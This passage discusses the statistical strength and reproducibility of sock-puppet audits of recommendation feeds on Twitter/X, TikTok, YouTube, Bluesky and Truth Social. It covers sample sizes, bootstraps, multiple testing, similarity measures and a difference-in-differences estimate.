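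In the mid-November counts, every Right drifter had more followers than every Left drifter, and every Left drifter had more than every Centre drifter. Even such a perfect separation between two groups of three has a 2 / 20, or 0.10, probability of arising by chance, because there are only 20 ways to split six accounts into two such groups and two of them separate the accounts perfectly, one in each direction. The t-test gives a lower probability only by assuming that growth rates follow a bell curve, which six accounts are too few to check. With six drifters per group, the probability of a perfect split would have been 2 / 924, or about 0.002, which would have met even the strict threshold but required 30 drifters instead of 15.

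For several other outcomes, Chen and colleagues did use one value per drifter in the main paper.

| Outcome | Right against Centre | Left against Centre | Right against Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the neighbourhood | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Transitivity of the neighbourhood | < 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| Share of links to low-credibility sites | < 0.001 | Not reported | < 0.001 |

The low-credibility result is the most robust. It passes the strict threshold against every group except Centre-Right, where p is 0.007. The difference in density between the Right and Left drifters doesn't pass. The comparison of bot scores counted each of the hundreds of friends per group as an observation, so its p-values are probably too small as well.

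Counting accounts still overstates the study's evidence if the claim is about conservative news sources in general. The unit of analysis for that claim is the source, and the study had one on each side.

### More accounts, and 14 personas

A larger sample mainly lets a study detect smaller differences. With three accounts per group, a difference has to be about three standard deviations for a t-test to detect it four times out of five. With 20 per group, about 0.9 standard deviations is enough, and with 30, about 0.7. Ye and colleagues ran 30 accounts per group, so they could detect differences about a quarter as large as the drifter experiment could. Their 9.79 million posts make the measurement of each account more precise, but the sample is still 120 accounts, and all 30 in each partisan group followed the same politicians.

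Morosini and colleagues had the most accounts, and were careful about what to count. Accounts with the same persona behaved almost alike, so the researchers treated the persona as the unit when they estimated amplification. They used a bootstrap, which works like this:

1. Draw 14 personas at random from the 14, allowing repeats, and take all the accounts of each.
2. Recalculate the amplification from these accounts.
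3. Repeat many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The resulting ranges are wide. Amplification is 39.2 percent for toxic posts, with a range of 14.4 to 69.7, and 23.3 percent for right-leaning posts, with a range of 15.8 to 31.9. Both ranges exclude zero, so the direction is fairly safe, but the figure for toxic posts could easily have been 20 or 60 percent with other personas. Bootstraps tend to give ranges that are too narrow when there are few units, and the figures for right-leaning users come from six personas.

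For the tests of age, gender and location, the researchers allowed for the similarity between days of the same account. They also estimated each effect separately for each persona, which gave 14 personas × 6 outcomes × 3 changed signals = 252 coefficients. Of these, 26 were significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would give about 13 (252 × 0.05 = 12.6), so perhaps half are real, but the results don't show which ones.

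The excess of significant results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 252 tests are not independent. If they were, the number of false positives would usually fall between 6 and 19, and 26 would be very unlikely. But the three changed groups of a persona share one unchanged group, planned at 20 accounts and smaller after the registration failures. If those few accounts happened to see unusual feeds, all three signals would seem to have an effect. The outcomes also overlap, since a right-leaning post is also a political one. Morosini and colleagues rely instead on a joint test, for each outcome, of the hypothesis that all the effects are zero. The test rejected this hypothesis for all six outcomes, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.022. That is better evidence, although such tests also become unreliable when each coefficient depends on so few accounts.

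One persona provides an accidental check on the noise, because its original and "new" locations were both California. It should show almost no effect of location on any outcome. If its six coefficients are as scattered as those of the other personas, the differences between personas are probably noise. A twin group for every persona would have provided the same check by design, but would have required 20 more accounts per persona.

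### The TikTok audits, four years on

A result larger than chance can still stop being true when the platform changes. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021. One account in each pair followed creators, liked videos, watched some videos longer or used another language or location, while the other only scrolled at the same pace. Following creators had the strongest influence on the feed, but Boeker and Urman warned that their findings might hold only for a short time.

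In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated much of this design, along with part of a 2024 audit by Vombatkere and colleagues.

| | Earlier audits | Re-run in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following | Watching |
| Watching more than 75 percent of a video | Little further effect | Strong effect when watched four times over |
| Location | Changes the feed | Changes the feed |
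| Share of videos that match known interests | 30–50% | About 36% |
| Similarity between feeds of identical accounts | 35% | 10% |

The broad findings held in the re-run, but the order of importance changed. For accounts that liked videos, the share of matching videos fell for about 1,000 videos, then rose above the level reached by accounts that only watched. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok now responds to a like by trying out more topics before it settles on some. Earlier work had treated a fall in the popularity of recommended videos as a sign of personalisation, since a feed that learns a user's tastes should show more niche videos. This measure failed in the re-run because popularity also fell for the control accounts, in some cases by about two thirds.

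Mosnar and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation. The first is that conditions had changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream, and the system may explore more than it used to. The researchers also had to replace some of the original interests, which included a sports event held in 2021. The second is that the original method may have been flawed. In some of the earlier tests, the accounts watched a smaller share of each video they were supposed to like than of the other videos, which would have given TikTok the opposite signal to the one the researchers intended. The re-run has a weakness too, because TikTok apparently didn't register likes and follows made on its website.

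The drop in similarity from 35 to 10 percent, which Mosnar and colleagues read as a sign of greater diversity, may partly come from a difference in how similarity was calculated. Boeker and Urman describe measuring the overlap between everything two accounts saw. Mosnar and colleagues describe comparing each video in one feed with each video in the other and averaging over all the pairs. If two feeds contain the same ten videos, each with a different hashtag, the overlap is 100 percent, but only 10 of the 100 pairs match, so the average similarity is 10 percent.

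Chance could also explain some of the reversal. Both teams generally compared one active account with one control account in each test. Boeker and Urman ran each pair about 20 times, but with the same two accounts each time. Mosnar and colleagues repeated a few tests with fresh accounts and found no significant differences, which helps, but two pairs are still very few. Nobody can now tell how much of the change came from TikTok, because that would require running the uncorrected 2021 method alongside a corrected one on the same platform in the same week.

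In 2026, *The DSA's Blind Spot* still listed poor reproducibility and short-lived results among the limits of such audits. Some audits can't be repeated at all. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* notes that many studies of YouTube relied on functions of its programming interface that no longer exist.

### A YouTube audit built to be compared

An older re-run on YouTube went better because its design stayed close to the original. In March 2021, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues repeated parts of a mid-2019 audit by Hussein and colleagues for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2021). They reused as many of the original topics, search queries and videos as they could, and labelled videos by the same rules. To deal with noise, they ran each topic ten times in parallel.

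The accounts watched 40 videos that promoted a conspiracy theory and then 40 that debunked it, searching for the topic along the way. The researchers gave every search result a value x of +1 if it promoted the misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it was neutral. They scored a page of n results with a formula from the earlier audit, which gives more weight to results near the top:

score = Σ xᵣ × (n − r + 1) / (n(n + 1) / 2)

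Here r is the position on the page. If a page shows three results, a promoting video first, a neutral one second and a debunking one third, the score is (3 + 0 − 1) / 6, or about +0.33. In the reverse order, it would be about −0.33.

YouTube had promised to recommend less misinformation, so the team expected better scores than in 2019. They found less misinformation about the moon landing and chemtrails, more about vaccination, and partly worse results for the September 11 attacks. Watching the debunking videos generally improved the recommendations, though the size of the improvement varied by topic.

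Because the measure and the starting videos stayed the same, a change in the scores has fewer possible causes than the change on TikTok. But the supply of videos also changed, especially on vaccines during the pandemic. The comparison shows what a user who searched for these topics would have seen in each year, and it is a fair test of whether YouTube's promise had worked for that user. However, it can't separate the effect of a worse algorithm from that of a worse supply of videos.

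### One design on three platforms

Running the same accounts on several platforms at once removes differences in timing, but the platforms still carry different content. Caki's (2026) University of Padua thesis, *Comparing Algorithmic Curation Across Social Media Platforms Using Sock Puppet Agents*, did this on X, Bluesky and Donald Trump's Truth Social between December 2025 and May 2026. Its left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral personas collected 350,327 posts.

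| Platform | Political share of the feed without any signal | Slant of that feed | Response to personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20.7% | Right of centre | Strongest |
| Bluesky | 35.5% | Strongly left | Weak |
| Truth Social | 78.5% | Right | Right-leaning for every persona |

On X, a left-leaning persona moved its feed by more than one step on Caki's scale of political leaning, while the other personas moved theirs much less. Caki concludes that the platform, rather than the persona, sets the baseline, and suggests that users have sorted themselves into networks that match their views. This sorting is very likely part of the explanation. A feed on Truth Social can hardly lean left if few people there post anything left-leaning, however its algorithm ranks posts, so the table compares whole platforms rather than algorithms.

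X's rightward starting point agrees with Ye's neutral accounts from autumn 2024, even though the accounts were designed differently. Caki's collection also straddles X's release of a rewritten system on 20 January 2026, and the other two platforms could help to show whether anything changed. With political shares from before and after that date, the estimate would be

effect of the change = (X after − X before) − (Bluesky after − Bluesky before)

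If political posts rose by 6 points on X and by 4 on Bluesky in the same months, the news probably explains 4 of the 6 points, and X's new system at most 2. This assumes that the news affected both networks equally, which is doubtful because their users are so different, and that X began using the new system when it published it. Still, this is a better estimate of the system's effect than the change on X alone.

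### What an old audit can still show

X has replaced most of what the published audits measured. Bekavac and Mayer report that the code from 2023 multiplied the scores of paying, "verified" authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By September 2025 those boosts no longer ran, although verification still fed into the ranking model. An audit from early 2023 that found X amplified paying users may have been right, but its figure would be a poor guide to X in 2025. The public code doesn't always show what was running at a given time, because it received only two substantial updates between its first release and the 2026 rewrite, although Musk had spoken of changes every 24 to 48 hours.

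An audit remains good evidence about the period it covered. If a regulator wants to know whether X favoured one party's posts in November 2024, later changes to the system don't matter. Findings about what can happen also remain valid. The drifters showed that accounts without political preferences could end up among low-credibility news on Twitter, though this may no longer happen in the same way.

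Claims about how feeds work now need more support than claims about the period studied, and the exact sizes of effects are the least likely to still hold. Studies repeatedly found a rightward tilt in ranking on Twitter and X between 2020 and 2024, so it is reasonable to expect some of it to remain in 2026. The claim that follows matter more than likes on TikTok has been retested only once, with a different result.

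Researchers who keep full recordings of the posts, their order and the time of each session can score them again with a better classifier, or apply the same measure to feeds from a later year. Mosnar and colleagues published their code and data so that others could do this.
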